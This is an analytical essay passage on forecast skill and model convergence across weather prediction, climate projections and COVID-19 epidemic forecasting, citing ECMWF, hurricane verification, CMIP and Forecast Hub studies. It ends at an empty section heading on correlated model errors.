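Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have gained about one day per decade by this score. Bauer and colleagues found that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. The comparison is fair because it scores the same quantity in the same way, and it uses thousands of forecasts.

Forecasts for the southern hemisphere were initially less accurate than those for the north because the south has fewer ground stations. *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* (Simmons and Hollingsworth, 2001) reports that three-day forecasts for the south in the early 1980s were only a little better than five-day forecasts for the north. By 2001 the gap had almost closed, mainly because satellites had improved and forecasting centres had learned to use satellite data.

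Progress has continued since then, though not on every measure. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report that the error of ECMWF's six-day forecast reached its lowest level yet in both hemispheres. In the north it did so even though the error of a no-change forecast rose, which suggests the weather had become harder to predict. In the south the weather was slightly easier to predict. The share of ensemble forecasts with a large error in surface temperature has fallen from about 7% to 3% over 20 years.

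However, the lead time at which ECMWF's main single forecast drops below 80% correlation has not clearly increased recently. Haiden and colleagues attribute this partly to natural variation between years and partly to the ensemble improving more than the single forecast. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that an upgrade in November 2024 improved the ensemble's upper-air scores more than any other single change since 2011.

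### The forecasting centres drew together

Simmons and Hollingsworth compared the global forecasting systems of ECMWF, the UK Met Office and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction, and found that all three had become considerably more accurate. ECMWF's forecasts for the northern hemisphere gained about a day of range between 1990 and 2001, and those for the southern hemisphere gained a day in three years.

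Over the last few of those years, the centres' estimates of the starting state also became more similar. The table gives typical differences and errors in the 500-hectopascal height, in metres.

| | North, first year | North, last year | South, first year | South, last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF and Met Office starting states, December–March (1997/98 to 2000/01) | 14.1 | 9.7 | 20.7 | 11.5 |
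| ECMWF and Met Office starting states, June–August (1998 to 2001) | 10.6 | 8.2 | 29.7 | 14.2 |
| Error of ECMWF's one-day forecast (1996/97 to 2000/01) | 13.4 | 9.1 | 19.7 | 10.7 |

Simmons and Hollingsworth warned that starting states aren't necessarily more accurate when they are closer to each other. But both centres' forecasts had also become much better, so they concluded that both sets of starting states had become more accurate.

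Some of the causes of this agreement would look suspicious in a field that didn't score its forecasts. The centres used the same new satellite data. ECMWF shared forecasting software with the French weather service and developed data assimilation methods with the American centre. Their systems probably became more alike as well as more accurate, and the starting states alone could not have shown how much each change contributed to the agreement.

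The scores may be circular, because each centre usually judges its forecasts against its own later estimate of the atmosphere. Simmons and Hollingsworth therefore also checked the forecasts against weather balloon measurements, and the southern forecasts still improved greatly. For one-day forecasts in the northern winter of 2001, the typical error was 14 metres against balloons and 10 metres against ECMWF's own estimates. Balloon measurements themselves have errors of about 10 metres, which is enough to explain the difference (10² + 10² ≈ 14²).

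They also estimated how far the two centres were wrong in the same direction. If two starting states have typical errors $a_1$ and $a_2$ with correlation $r$, the typical difference $d$ between them satisfies

$$d^2 = a_1^2 + a_2^2 - 2r\,a_1a_2$$

The two centres' starting states differed by 9.7 metres in the north in the last winter. Their one-day forecast errors had a correlation of about 0.4, and ECMWF's were smaller than the Met Office's by a ratio of 10 to 14. Simmons and Hollingsworth assumed the same correlation and ratio for errors in the starting states, which gave errors of about 7 metres for ECMWF and 10 for the Met Office. Treating the errors as independent would have given about 5.6 and 7.9, roughly a fifth lower. Because the centres shared some error, their agreement made them look somewhat more accurate than they were, but Simmons and Hollingsworth had enough scored forecasts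 to allow for this.

The centres' models still differ enough to make combining them worthwhile. *Forward looking evidence based decision making for operational environmental modeling* (Tolman, 2024) gives average correlation scores for eight-day forecasts in 2013–17. The main US global model scored 0.61, the average of the US ensemble 0.70, and a combination of the US, Canadian and US Navy ensembles 0.73.

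Forecasts did not always become more alike as models improved, which supports Jebeile and Barberousse's doubts about that step in the argument. ECMWF compares forecasts for the same date that it started a day apart. Between 1981 and 1994, small differences between such forecasts began to grow faster as the model improved. Simmons and his colleagues thought this growth had probably become realistic, since real weather also magnifies small disturbances. In the winter of 2001, 21-day forecasts started a day apart differed about as much as two winter days picked at random. Staying close together would have been a sign that the model magnified small differences too slowly.

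### Better models or better observations?

Meteorologists separate the effect of better models from that of better observations by running one fixed version of a forecasting system on past dates, using the observations from those dates. They do this as part of a *reanalysis*, which reconstructs decades of past weather with a single system.

Suppose that five-day forecasts had a typical error of 100 in 1980 and have one of 50 today, and that today's forecasting system has an error of 70 when run on the 1980 observations. If the weather was equally hard to predict in both years, improvements in the system account for a reduction of 30 and better observations for the other 20. Simmons, in *Observations, assimilation and the improvement of global weather prediction*, made comparisons of this type with ERA-40, an ECMWF reanalysis that begins in 1957. Discussing the northern hemisphere results,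 Rabier notes that forecasts from a fixed system became more accurate over the years, which shows that the observing system improved.

ECMWF now uses forecasts from a later reanalysis, ERA5, as a benchmark for its current ones. Both sets cover the same weather, so easier weather can't explain a growing lead over ERA5. A chart in ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* shows that lead rising steadily from 2009 to 2025 for wind, temperature and pressure. Most of the gain must have come from the forecasting system, including its use of observations. Some may have come from new instruments whose data ERA5's fixed system wasn't built to use.

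The benchmark also helps distinguish changes in forecast quality from changes in how hard the weather is to predict. ECMWF's rainfall forecasts got worse from 2022, but ERA5's did too, so Haiden and colleagues attribute the decline to the weather. ECMWF's three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone positions recently reached their smallest average error, slightly under 150 km, but they had hardly improved relative to ERA5 for a few years, and part of the record was due to an easier season.

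ECMWF's tests of its own system provide a second line of evidence for the late 1990s. Before adopting each change, ECMWF ran the old and new versions on the same dates. Simmons and Hollingsworth added up the improvements measured in those trials and found that the total closely matched the actual fall in one-day error. Several of the changes were better ways to use satellite data, though, so some of the gains depended on having satellites as well as on improving the system.

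### When a narrow spread deserves trust

An ensemble's members agree closely on some days and differ widely on others. Forecasters can test whether they should be more confident when the members agree. In a well-tuned ensemble, the typical error of the members' average matches their typical spread, measured as a standard deviation, over many forecasts. The real weather then behaves like one more member. Climate statisticians have sometimes assumed this about their models, but weather forecasters can check it.

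Average spread can match average error even when spread does not predict the error on a particular day. If the spread were 10 metres on half of all days and 30 on the rest, while the error was always about 20, the averages would match, but a narrow spread would not indicate a smaller error. Haiden and colleagues therefore sort forecasts into equal groups by spread and calculate the average error in each. In six-day forecasts, the average error generally fell with the spread, and by about the same amount. The relation was considerably weaker in one-day forecasts. Close agreement is thus a good reason to trust a particular six-day forecast, but a weaker reason to trust a forecast for tomorrow.

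When spread and error don't match, forecasters adjust the ensemble. They make larger changes to the starting states or vary the approximate formulas more if the members agree too closely, and do the opposite if the members are too scattered. They can also use past forecasts to correct a steady bias.

ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade shows how hard it is to get an ensemble's spread right. A new way of varying the model's formulas increased the spread of surface winds, which helped to improve the ensemble's one-day wind score by 12% in the northern winter. But some members then produced rather extreme scenarios, so ECMWF will probably reduce the spread again. The upgrade also cut one kind of change to the starting states by 15%. In the winter of 2024–25, the members' temperature forecasts for about 1.5 km up were still too similar, more so than in previous years.

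The spread of a weather ensemble therefore depends partly on its designers, who choose how much the members differ. They justify their interpretation of the spread by comparing it with outcomes. In a field with few outcomes, modellers could build an ensemble in the same way but could not tune it.

One case can't show whether an ensemble is well tuned. NOAA, the US agency that runs the National Hurricane Center, reports that models disagreed widely about the track of Hurricane Melissa in October 2025. The official forecast issued four days before the storm reached Jamaica was only 11 nautical miles off. A wide spread makes a large error more likely, but some forecasts will still be accurate.

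### Hurricane tracks and hurricane strength

Forecasts of a hurricane's path have improved much more than forecasts of its strength. The path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which global models simulate well, while the strength depends heavily on small-scale processes near the hurricane's core.

In 1980 the National Hurricane Center's Atlantic forecasts missed a storm's position by an average of about 240 nautical miles two days ahead and 350 three days ahead (converted from figures reported by 13News Now). By 2015–19 those averages had fallen to 65 and 96, according to Tropical Storm Risk. WeatherNation's *The State of Hurricane Forecasting* reports that errors in the 2010s were 30–40% smaller than in the 2000s and no more than about half the size of those in the 1990s. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) reports that the Center's Atlantic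 track forecasts set accuracy records at every lead time in 2024. In 2025 the average two-day error was 53 nautical miles.

Easier storms could explain one good year, but they are unlikely to explain four decades of improvement. McAdie and Lawrence, in *Improvements in Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting in the Atlantic Basin, 1970–98*, adjusted for the difficulty of each year's storms before judging the trend, following a method from 1981. In 2025, Atlantic track skill measured against the Center's baseline was near its highest level. In the eastern Pacific, long-term improvements in both error and skill have levelled off in recent years, although 2025 was exceptionally good.

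By contrast, Tolman writes, errors in official forecasts of hurricane strength varied a lot but fell little for many years, and physics-based hurricane models had effectively no skill. A US research programme then concentrated on the problem and reduced one model's error by about 10% a year for five years. Cangialosi and colleagues find that official strength forecasts have been more skilful in the past 10–15 years than in the 1990s and 2000s, though their error has fallen only modestly.

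Cangialosi and colleagues report that two-day forecasts of wind speed in Atlantic storms were off by an average of 13.7 knots in 2025, a year when many storms strengthened quickly. The official goal was 10 knots. In the eastern Pacific, the Center's forecasters set accuracy records two and three days ahead, helped by storms that were easier than usual to forecast. Even there, strength forecasts were generally only 30–40% better than the baseline, compared with 60–75% for track forecasts.

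Over 2023–25, ECMWF's physics-based model was the best single conventional model for Atlantic hurricane tracks, but it had little or no skill at predicting hurricane strength. If such a model's strength forecasts moved closer to those of other models, its accuracy on tracks would be no reason to trust its strength forecasts.

### Models that learn from past weather

Machine-learning (ML) weather models have rivalled physics-based ones since about 2023. Developers train them on decades of reconstructed weather, usually the ERA5 dataset, to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the present one. ECMWF put its own ML model, AIFS, into daily use in February 2025 and added an ensemble version in July. An AIFS forecast takes far less energy to run than a physics-based one.

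AIFS's medium-range errors are typically 5–15% lower than those of ECMWF's physics-based system, according to Haiden and Chevallier. For rainfall, the advantage is half a day to a day of lead time. For the large-scale weather pattern, Haiden and colleagues estimated that several ML models were ahead of ECMWF's physics-based system by about a third of a day, which was about as large as that system's lead over other centres' physics-based systems. ECMWF upgraded both of its systems in 2026, so the margins may have changed. The physics-based system still uses a finer grid, 9 km compared with 31 km for AIFS.

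Cangialosi and colleagues found that in 2025 a Google DeepMind model slightly beat the official hurricane track forecasts in the Atlantic up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it beat them from two to five days ahead. The model was available for only part of that season. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by September 2026 it was the most accurate track model in both oceans and still ahead of the official forecasts.

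*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that in October 2026 conventional models at first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. Anyone who had trusted the agreement among the conventional models would have prepared the wrong coast. The ML models did not all agree with one another either. An analysis in Lowry (2026), *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, sorts the hurricane models into three camps.

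Still, many ML models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made with an older version of its physics-based model, so any fault in ERA5 can reach all of them. The ML models that ECMWF runs, including AIFS, also begin each forecast from the physics-based system's starting state. If AIFS and the physics-based model agree about next week, they may share an error from that starting state.

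ML models show some signs of shared weaknesses. AIFS and several others all lost a little skill in the year to October 2025, according to the national experts who review ECMWF's forecasts. Haiden and colleagues find that the ML models' lead over physics-based forecasts tends to shrink with time unless developers retrain them on recent weather. GraphCast, another Google DeepMind model, and AIFS also have almost the same skill at predicting the large-scale pattern, but this is weaker evidence because equally skilful models can make different mistakes.

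A shared error would probably do the most damage in record-breaking weather. A record is more extreme than anything at that place in the training data, so a learned model has to extrapolate. Models trained on the same historical data could all underestimate how extreme the weather will be, and their agreement would then be most misleading when people most need a warning. A physics-based model can also fail on a record, but its equations don't depend on data from similar past events.

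AIFS has the kind of fault this reasoning predicts. It forecasts the positions of tropical cyclones better than the physics-based system but makes the storms too weak, so its errors in strength are generally larger. Its coarser grid, which blurs the small core where winds are strongest, may be partly responsible. Not all learned models have this fault. DeepMind's model roughly matched the official forecasts of Atlantic hurricane strength at most lead times in 2025. Good average scores can hide a weakness like this because extremes are a small share of the cases, so forecasters have to score extremes separately to find it.

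Training the models on different data can make them less dependent on a common source. ECMWF researchers are developing a model that learns directly from observations and predicts future observations, without a reanalysis in between. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) reports progress on its medium-range forecasts. The model would still share satellites and weather stations with the others, but it would not automatically inherit ERA5's mistakes.

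## Climate projections: better models without convergence

A climate model solves much the same equations as a weather model, but modellers use it to simulate a century or more and estimate how average conditions will change. Meteorologists score their forecasts every day, while a climate projection takes decades to test. Climate models have become more detailed since the 1970s and reproduce today's climate better, but they haven't converged on how much the world will warm.

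### The models' range and the assessed range

Nobody can directly measure climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, because the deep ocean would take centuries to warm fully. In 1979 a committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it at about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C. The committee had results from two modelling groups. Syukuro Manabe, who led one of them, later said that his model gave about 2°C and the other about 4°C, and that Charney widened the range by half a degree at each end.

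Modelling centres now run the same experiments and pool the results in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Each phase of the project corresponds to a generation of models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, reports the range of sensitivities across each generation. It also gives an *assessed* range, which draws on other evidence and should have at least a two-thirds chance of containing the true value.

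| Report | Models | Models' own range (°C) | Assessed range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | Two groups' models | about 2–4 | 1.5–4.5 |
| IPCC, 2007 | CMIP3 | 2.1–4.4 | 2–4.5 |
| IPCC, 2013 | CMIP5 | 2.1–4.7 | 1.5–4.5 |
| IPCC, 2021 | CMIP6 | 1.8–5.6 | 2.5–4 |

People often confuse the assessed range of climate sensitivity with the range of the models' estimates. Jebeile and Barberousse, for instance, give 1.5–4.5°C as the range of the CMIP3 models, but that is Charney's assessed range. Between 2013 and 2021, the assessed range halved in width, while the models' range grew by almost half. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* (2024) reports "no systematic convergence" in the models' estimates.

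Some of the widening may come from having more models, since adding a model can widen a range but never narrow it. Jebeile and Barberousse count 23 models in CMIP5 and 88 in CMIP6. If sensitivities were normally distributed, that increase alone would widen the expected range by about a quarter. The real effect was probably smaller, because many of the 88 are versions of one another.

The latest assessed range for climate sensitivity comes from Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues (2021), in *The Earth’s Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of that year's IPCC report. Their best estimate is 3°C, and their 90% range is 2–5°C. They combined studies of individual processes such as cloud formation, the warming observed since the nineteenth century, evidence from ancient climates, and *emergent constraints*, which are relationships across models between something observable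 today and something in the future. For example, if the models that warmed quickly in recent decades also warm quickly later, the observed warming indicates which projections are more plausible. The IPCC did not use the CMIP6 models' sensitivities directly as evidence, though models contributed to several of these methods.

The assessed range narrowed in 2007, widened in 2013 after estimates based on observed warming came out low, and narrowed again in 2021. Forster and colleagues reconciled the low estimates with the others by arguing that the geographical pattern of warming has so far limited the total, and that this effect will weaken. Correcting an outlying result until it agrees with the rest deserves some suspicion, as past measurements of the speed of light show, but they had a physical reason for the correction. The correction weakened their case in one respect, because they concluded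 that observed warming can't set an upper limit on sensitivity by itself. They also reduced the uncertainty about clouds by about half, using satellite observations and detailed simulations.

### Models that run hot

Climate scientists call models with implausibly high sensitivity "hot". *Increased risk of near term global warming due to a recent AMOC weakening* reports that a third of the CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 4.5°C, the top of the range in the IPCC's 2013 report. A fifth exceeded that report's range for the *transient* response, the warming after carbon dioxide has grown by 1% a year for 70 years and doubled.

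Forster and colleagues trace the extra warming in some of these models, with medium confidence, to simulated clouds outside the tropics, which modellers had changed to match satellite observations better. A note from WCRP, the research programme that runs CMIP, also lists clouds and their interactions with airborne particles as likely causes.

One fairly well understood mechanism involves clouds over the Southern Ocean, which had too much ice and too little liquid water in many older models. As the air warmed, droplets replaced the ice and the clouds reflected more sunlight, which slowed the warming. Modellers who corrected the clouds weakened this effect. Their clouds were more realistic, but the model as a whole may not have been, perhaps because the old error had been offsetting another one.

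Forster and colleagues found that some hot models fit recent warming and ancient climates less well than models with moderate sensitivity. Some of the least sensitive models also fit the ancient climates poorly. The IPCC therefore based its projected warming on several lines of evidence rather than on the spread of the CMIP6 projections alone. This gave a narrower range, and the IPCC kept the hottest models as a guide to unlikely but severe outcomes. Researchers who need the output of individual models, to study rainfall for instance, can leave out models whose response is outside the assessed range. They can also study the climate at 2°C of warming, whichever year a model reaches it.

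Leaving out hot models makes the remaining projections agree more closely. This is reasonable if observations justify it, but the closer agreement is not extra evidence. Researchers also cannot count the remaining models' match with observed warming as a successful test, because they used that match to select the models.

### Why a better model can disagree with the others

Jebeile and Barberousse explain the lack of convergence by dividing a climate model into two kinds of components, following the climate scientist Hervé Le Treut. *Stable* components rest on well-established physics, such as the conservation of energy and the absorption of heat by greenhouse gases. *Sensitive* components represent less well understood processes that can amplify or dampen warming, such as clouds, the carbon cycle and melting ice. Modellers usually represent these processes with approximate formulas, which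 differ between modelling centres.

Faster computers have allowed modellers to add more sensitive components. With a finer grid, models can represent smaller processes, and with more computing power they can include whole new systems, such as vegetation that responds to the climate. Each addition corrects an omission but also introduces uncertain settings and new interactions. Better knowledge of a process should reduce disagreement about it, but Jebeile and Barberousse think these additions have so far cancelled out that gain.

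Suppose three models are perfect except that they all leave out a process that will add 0.5°C of warming. They agree exactly, and all are 0.5°C too low. Their modellers then add the process, using formulas that put its effect at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8°C. The range widens from zero to 0.6°C, but no model is now more than 0.3°C off and their average is exactly right. The IPCC made a similar point in 2013, writing that such increases in range "merely reflect the quantification of previously unmeasured sources of uncertainty".

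More detail can narrow or widen the spread among models. Jebeile and Barberousse cite Fosser and colleagues (2020), who found that a finer grid helped to reduce the spread, and Pichelli and colleagues (2021), who found that a finer grid increased it, even though the average of the models became more accurate.

### Should progress bring convergence?

Some philosophers of science give agreement among models more weight than Parker did, who doubted that it showed much about climate predictions. Elisabeth Lloyd argues that agreement, together with varied evidence for the models' assumptions, supports the "causal core" the models share, and that disagreement indicates unreliability. Eric Winsberg holds that closer agreement justifies more confidence, provided the models are diverse enough to rule out rival explanations. On views like these, models should converge as a field makes progress.

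Climate model projections have not converged so far. In *Robustness and uncertainties in the new CMIP5 climate model projections* (2012), Reto Knutti and Jan Sedláček compared the CMIP5 models with the older CMIP3 models and found about the same spread of projected warming, although the newer models represented more processes in greater detail. They thought narrower uncertainty was too limited a definition of progress. Thomas Reichler and Junsu Kim had already found in 2008 that successive generations of models were getting better at simulating many features of the observed climate. Tuning may account for part of that improvement, but it is hard to argue that the models were getting worse.

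Lloyd and Winsberg could accept all this. The models agree that greenhouse gases will warm the planet substantially, and every model in the CMIP generations in the table has a sensitivity of at least 1.5°C. The models disagree about how much the planet will warm, which depends heavily on the sensitive components. Jebeile and Barberousse also allow that convergence may come later, as scientists come to understand those components well enough to make them stable.

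They argue that a steady or slightly wider spread is compatible with progress if the models are improving in other ways, but that a significant increase would have been a serious warning. A weakness of this argument is that they don't say how large an increase would count as significant. They call the CMIP6 increase slight, yet the range grew by almost half, and the IPCC found that some of the models that widened it fit observations less well.

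Jebeile and Barberousse prefer independent models to a narrow spread. They borrow an analogy from the climate scientist Gab Abramowitz, in which several walkers report their positions and someone uses the average to estimate where the hilltop is. If all the walkers are on the south slope, the average is on the south slope too, however high they have climbed. If they are scattered around the hill, the average can be closer to the top than any of them. Reichler and Kim's results fit the analogy, since in each CMIP generation the average of all the models simulated the observed climate better than any single model did.

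But a wide spread is useful only if it comes from independent modelling. A centre that submitted a carelessly built model with a climate sensitivity of 8°C would widen the spread and probably make the average worse. Modellers therefore need to know how their models are related as well as how far apart the projections are.

### Counting related models

The models in CMIP are not independent. Some centres submit several versions of one model, and different centres sometimes use the same ocean or atmosphere component. The usual summary gives every model equal weight, so large groups of related models have more influence. Suppose one centre submits three versions of a model with a climate sensitivity of 4°C, and two other centres submit one model each, with sensitivities of 3°C and 2°C. The average is 3.4°C if each model has equal weight and 3°C if each centre does.

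Weighting the models is an obvious remedy, but researchers disagree about what makes two models dependent. *From Many to One* (Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion, 2021) lists several definitions, including similar output, descent from the same earlier model, shared components and correlated errors. Similar output is a doubtful criterion, since two independent models may agree because both are right.

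Rewarding agreement can be worse. Cressie and colleagues describe a 2002 scheme that gave more weight to models that matched observations and were close to the consensus. The scheme did not account for dependence between models, so a group of near-copies could form the consensus and then gain weight for agreeing with it.

In *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature*, Sansom, Cummins and colleagues (2022) found that their warming projections depended on which climate models they used. They fitted a simple three-layer model of heat flow to each of a set of CMIP5 models, used the spread of the fitted settings as a starting estimate for the real climate, and then updated that estimate with temperatures observed since 1850. For their main analysis, they chose 13 models with few components in common and estimated a 0.72 chance that warming would exceed 2°C in 2100 under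 a moderate-emissions scenario. When they used all 24 models that had the necessary data, the estimate was 0.85.

The underlying estimates changed much less. The median sensitivity rose from 3.2 to 3.6°C, and the median projected warming between 1986–2005 and the last two decades of this century rose from 1.5 to 1.6°C. The probability changed so much because the 2°C threshold is near the middle of the projected range, so a small shift in the range moves many possible outcomes across the threshold.

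Sansom and colleagues take the jump as a warning about including several versions of the same model. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because some of the 11 extra models were not near-copies of the first 13 and could also have changed the answer. Still, the choice of models mattered more than an allowance for errors they might share. When Sansom and colleagues assumed 20% more uncertainty about the real climate than the models' spread implied, the projected warming did not change.

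They also tested their method by treating each model in turn as the real world and predicting its future from the others. The stated ranges were about right. The test could reveal faults in the method, but not an error common to all the models.

### How earlier projections turned out

A projection can be wrong because the model responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because people emit more or less than the modeller assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) tried to separate these causes in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with the warming observed after publication, up to 2017 at the latest. Ten matched observations to within the margin of uncertainty, four projected too much warming and three too little.

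They did not rerun the old models with actual emissions. Instead they compared how much warming each projection had for a given amount of *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. They expressed this as an implied transient response,

$$\text{implied response} = F_{2\times} \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the change in temperature, $\Delta F$ is the change in forcing from human activity, and $F_{2\times}$ is the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 0.9°C of warming from a forcing of 1.8, but forcing actually rose by 1.2 and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 50% too warm, but the implied response is 1.85°C in both cases, so the fault was in the assumed emissions. On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

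In 1988 James Hansen and his colleagues published three scenarios, and the one they considered most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it really did, particularly because they had expected more methane and halocarbons (such as refrigerant gases). After adjusting for this, the model's response still seems about 20% too strong (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), but Hausfather and colleagues found that this discrepancy was within the margin of uncertainty.

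Some projections were accurate partly by luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that temperatures adjust to greenhouse gases immediately, without the delay caused by the ocean, so they responded too strongly. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors partly cancelled. On a skill scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change, one projection from 1970 scored 0.91 for temperature but 0.41 for its response to forcing.

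These scores also allow a rough comparison of older and newer projections at similar lead times, here 27 to 30 years.

| Published | Number of projections | Average skill, temperature | Average skill, response to forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–72 | 5 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 1988–90 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The newer projections did worse on temperature but better on the response to forcing, as one would expect if modellers got better at physics but not at predicting emissions. Nine projections can't establish this, though. Three of the four newer ones are Hansen's scenarios, two of which he and his colleagues meant as extremes, and the uncertainty in a single score is often larger than the difference between the older and newer projections.

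The no-change baseline also favours the newer projections. In the early 1970s many people thought the world had been cooling for decades, so predicting any warming was an achievement. By 1990 warming was visible, and a forecast that extended the trend would have been harder to beat than that baseline.

RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded that the results should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That seems fair for global temperature, but the results are a reason to trust the physics that old and new models share, rather than to prefer the newest models. The earliest projections came from far simpler models with few sensitive components, and they predicted the global average about as well as later ones. Newer models may well be better at regional rainfall or other details that the old ones couldn't represent, but Hausfather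 and colleagues didn't test those. Nobody can check the CMIP6 models' projections against 30 years of observations until about 2050.

### The next generation

More than 30 modelling centres will probably contribute to CMIP7, according to Carbon Brief's *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*. In June, CMIP (2026) told the centres that its archive was ready to publish their data. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) reported in September that the first runs with the new scenarios took place in the spring and that initial results were due later in the year. CMIP7 does not yet seem to have a published range of climate sensitivities comparable to those for earlier generations, so it is too early to know whether its models have converged.

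The assessed range may narrow again in the meantime. In an abstract for *Climate Sensitivity, Radiative Feedbacks, and the Pattern Effect*, a session at EGU's geoscience conference in May 2026, V. Cooper combined evidence from ancient climates with the historical record. Accounting for the geographical pattern of warming produced tighter limits on climate sensitivity and on warming this century.

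CMIP7's temperature projections will be hard to compare with earlier ones because the emissions scenarios have changed. The highest scenario now has lower emissions than its predecessors, according to *Scenarios for CMIP7* from IAMC, a consortium of groups that build such scenarios. On a preliminary estimate, the lowest no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. The highest and lowest projections could therefore move closer together even if every model stayed the same. Comparing the models' sensitivities avoids this problem, because modellers calculate them from a standard experiment that doesn't depend on the scenarios.

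## Epidemic forecasts: many models, the same data, the same mistakes

Epidemic forecasters, like meteorologists, usually find out within weeks how far off their forecasts were. During the COVID-19 pandemic, dozens of teams in the United States forecast the same numbers every week in the same format, so researchers can measure how much a large group of models improved on a single one.

### How the COVID-19 Forecast Hub worked

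The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Universities, companies, government agencies and a few individuals sent it forecasts of reported cases, hospital admissions and deaths. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that by May 2022 the Hub had collected over 92 million predictions from 110 models.

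Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths made between April 2020 and October 2021, mostly for one to four weeks ahead. For each state and week, a team gave 23 numbers, each with a stated probability that deaths would be lower. The Hub combined the models into an ensemble by averaging their numbers at each probability level. From late July 2020 it used the median instead, which limits the effect of one faulty model.

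The baseline model assumed that deaths would stay at the latest week's number, with a range based on past weekly changes.

The main score, the *weighted interval score*, penalises a forecaster for wide ranges and for outcomes outside them. For a range meant to contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the penalty is

$$\text{width of the range} + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance by which the outcome missed it}$$

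Suppose a team gives a 50% range of 100 to 140 deaths and the state reports 150. The range is 40 wide and misses by 10, so the penalty is 40 + 4 × 10 = 80. For a 95% range, each death outside it would add 40 points to the penalty instead of 4. The full score combines the penalties for all the team's ranges with the error of its central forecast, and lower scores are better.

### The ensemble against its members

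Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models, including the ensemble and the baseline. On a scale where the baseline scores 1, the ensemble's weighted interval score was 0.61. The best two single models scored 0.63 and 0.64, and the worst scored 3.17. Only 17 of the 26 single models beat the baseline.

The ensemble was also the only model whose 50% and 95% ranges both contained the outcome about as often as they should have (53% and 90% of the time). Most teams were overconfident, and one team's 95% ranges contained the outcome only 31% of the time.

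The ensemble's main advantage was consistency. It gave the best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts. It was also the only one to beat the baseline in every state and territory that Cramer and colleagues scored.

### Turning points and new variants

The models also made a consistent error that these averages don't show. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at some of the sharpest waves and found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. In some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* describes a similar pattern in 2020–22, with forecasts too low at the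 start of waves and too high at the peaks.

Case forecasts were worse than death forecasts. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) reports that only seven of 22 models beat the baseline at state level. Forecasts of an increase were most common in weeks when cases were peaking. Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, so forecasters could use recent cases to predict deaths. They had no such early signal for cases and mostly extended the trend, which fails when the trend changes.

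In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the ensemble's 95% ranges for the next week's cases contained the outcome in fewer than half of states and territories. That share fell below half again as the Delta and Omicron variants spread. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the outcome was outside the 95% range in most places at every lead time.

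In early 2021, however, two models that simulated individual people predicted a fall in Polish cases. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* notes that both teams drew heavily on the effects of earlier restrictions in Poland. It calls their success rare but suggests that forecasters can predict a turning point by modelling its cause.

### Did later COVID-19 forecasts do better?

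By 2021 forecasters had a year of experience, and about 41 models were forecasting deaths each week, compared with four at the start. If experience and more models were enough to improve forecasts, those from the later waves should have been more reliable than earlier ones at the same lead time.

Later forecasts of COVID-19 cases were not more reliable than earlier ones. The ensemble's weighted interval score was at its worst in December 2021. On its own, that is weak evidence, because the score tends to rise with the number of cases. But the share of outcomes inside the 95% ranges also fell sharply, and that share doesn't depend on the size of the wave. The later waves may have been harder to forecast, since Omicron spread unusually fast and home testing changed which infections appeared in the official counts. So the models didn't necessarily get worse, but any improvement was too small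 to make their forecasts reliable when a new variant arrived.

LNQ-ens1 was the best model overall for forecasting cases, but its good average is weak evidence that anyone had solved the problem. Its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so the average leaves out two of the hardest periods.

The evidence on death forecasts is mixed. Different models did best in different phases of the pandemic, though the ensemble and one individual model, UMass-MechBayes, each ranked in the top three in three of the four phases. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts throughout, so the gap did not narrow as forecasters gained experience.

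### How alike were the models' errors?

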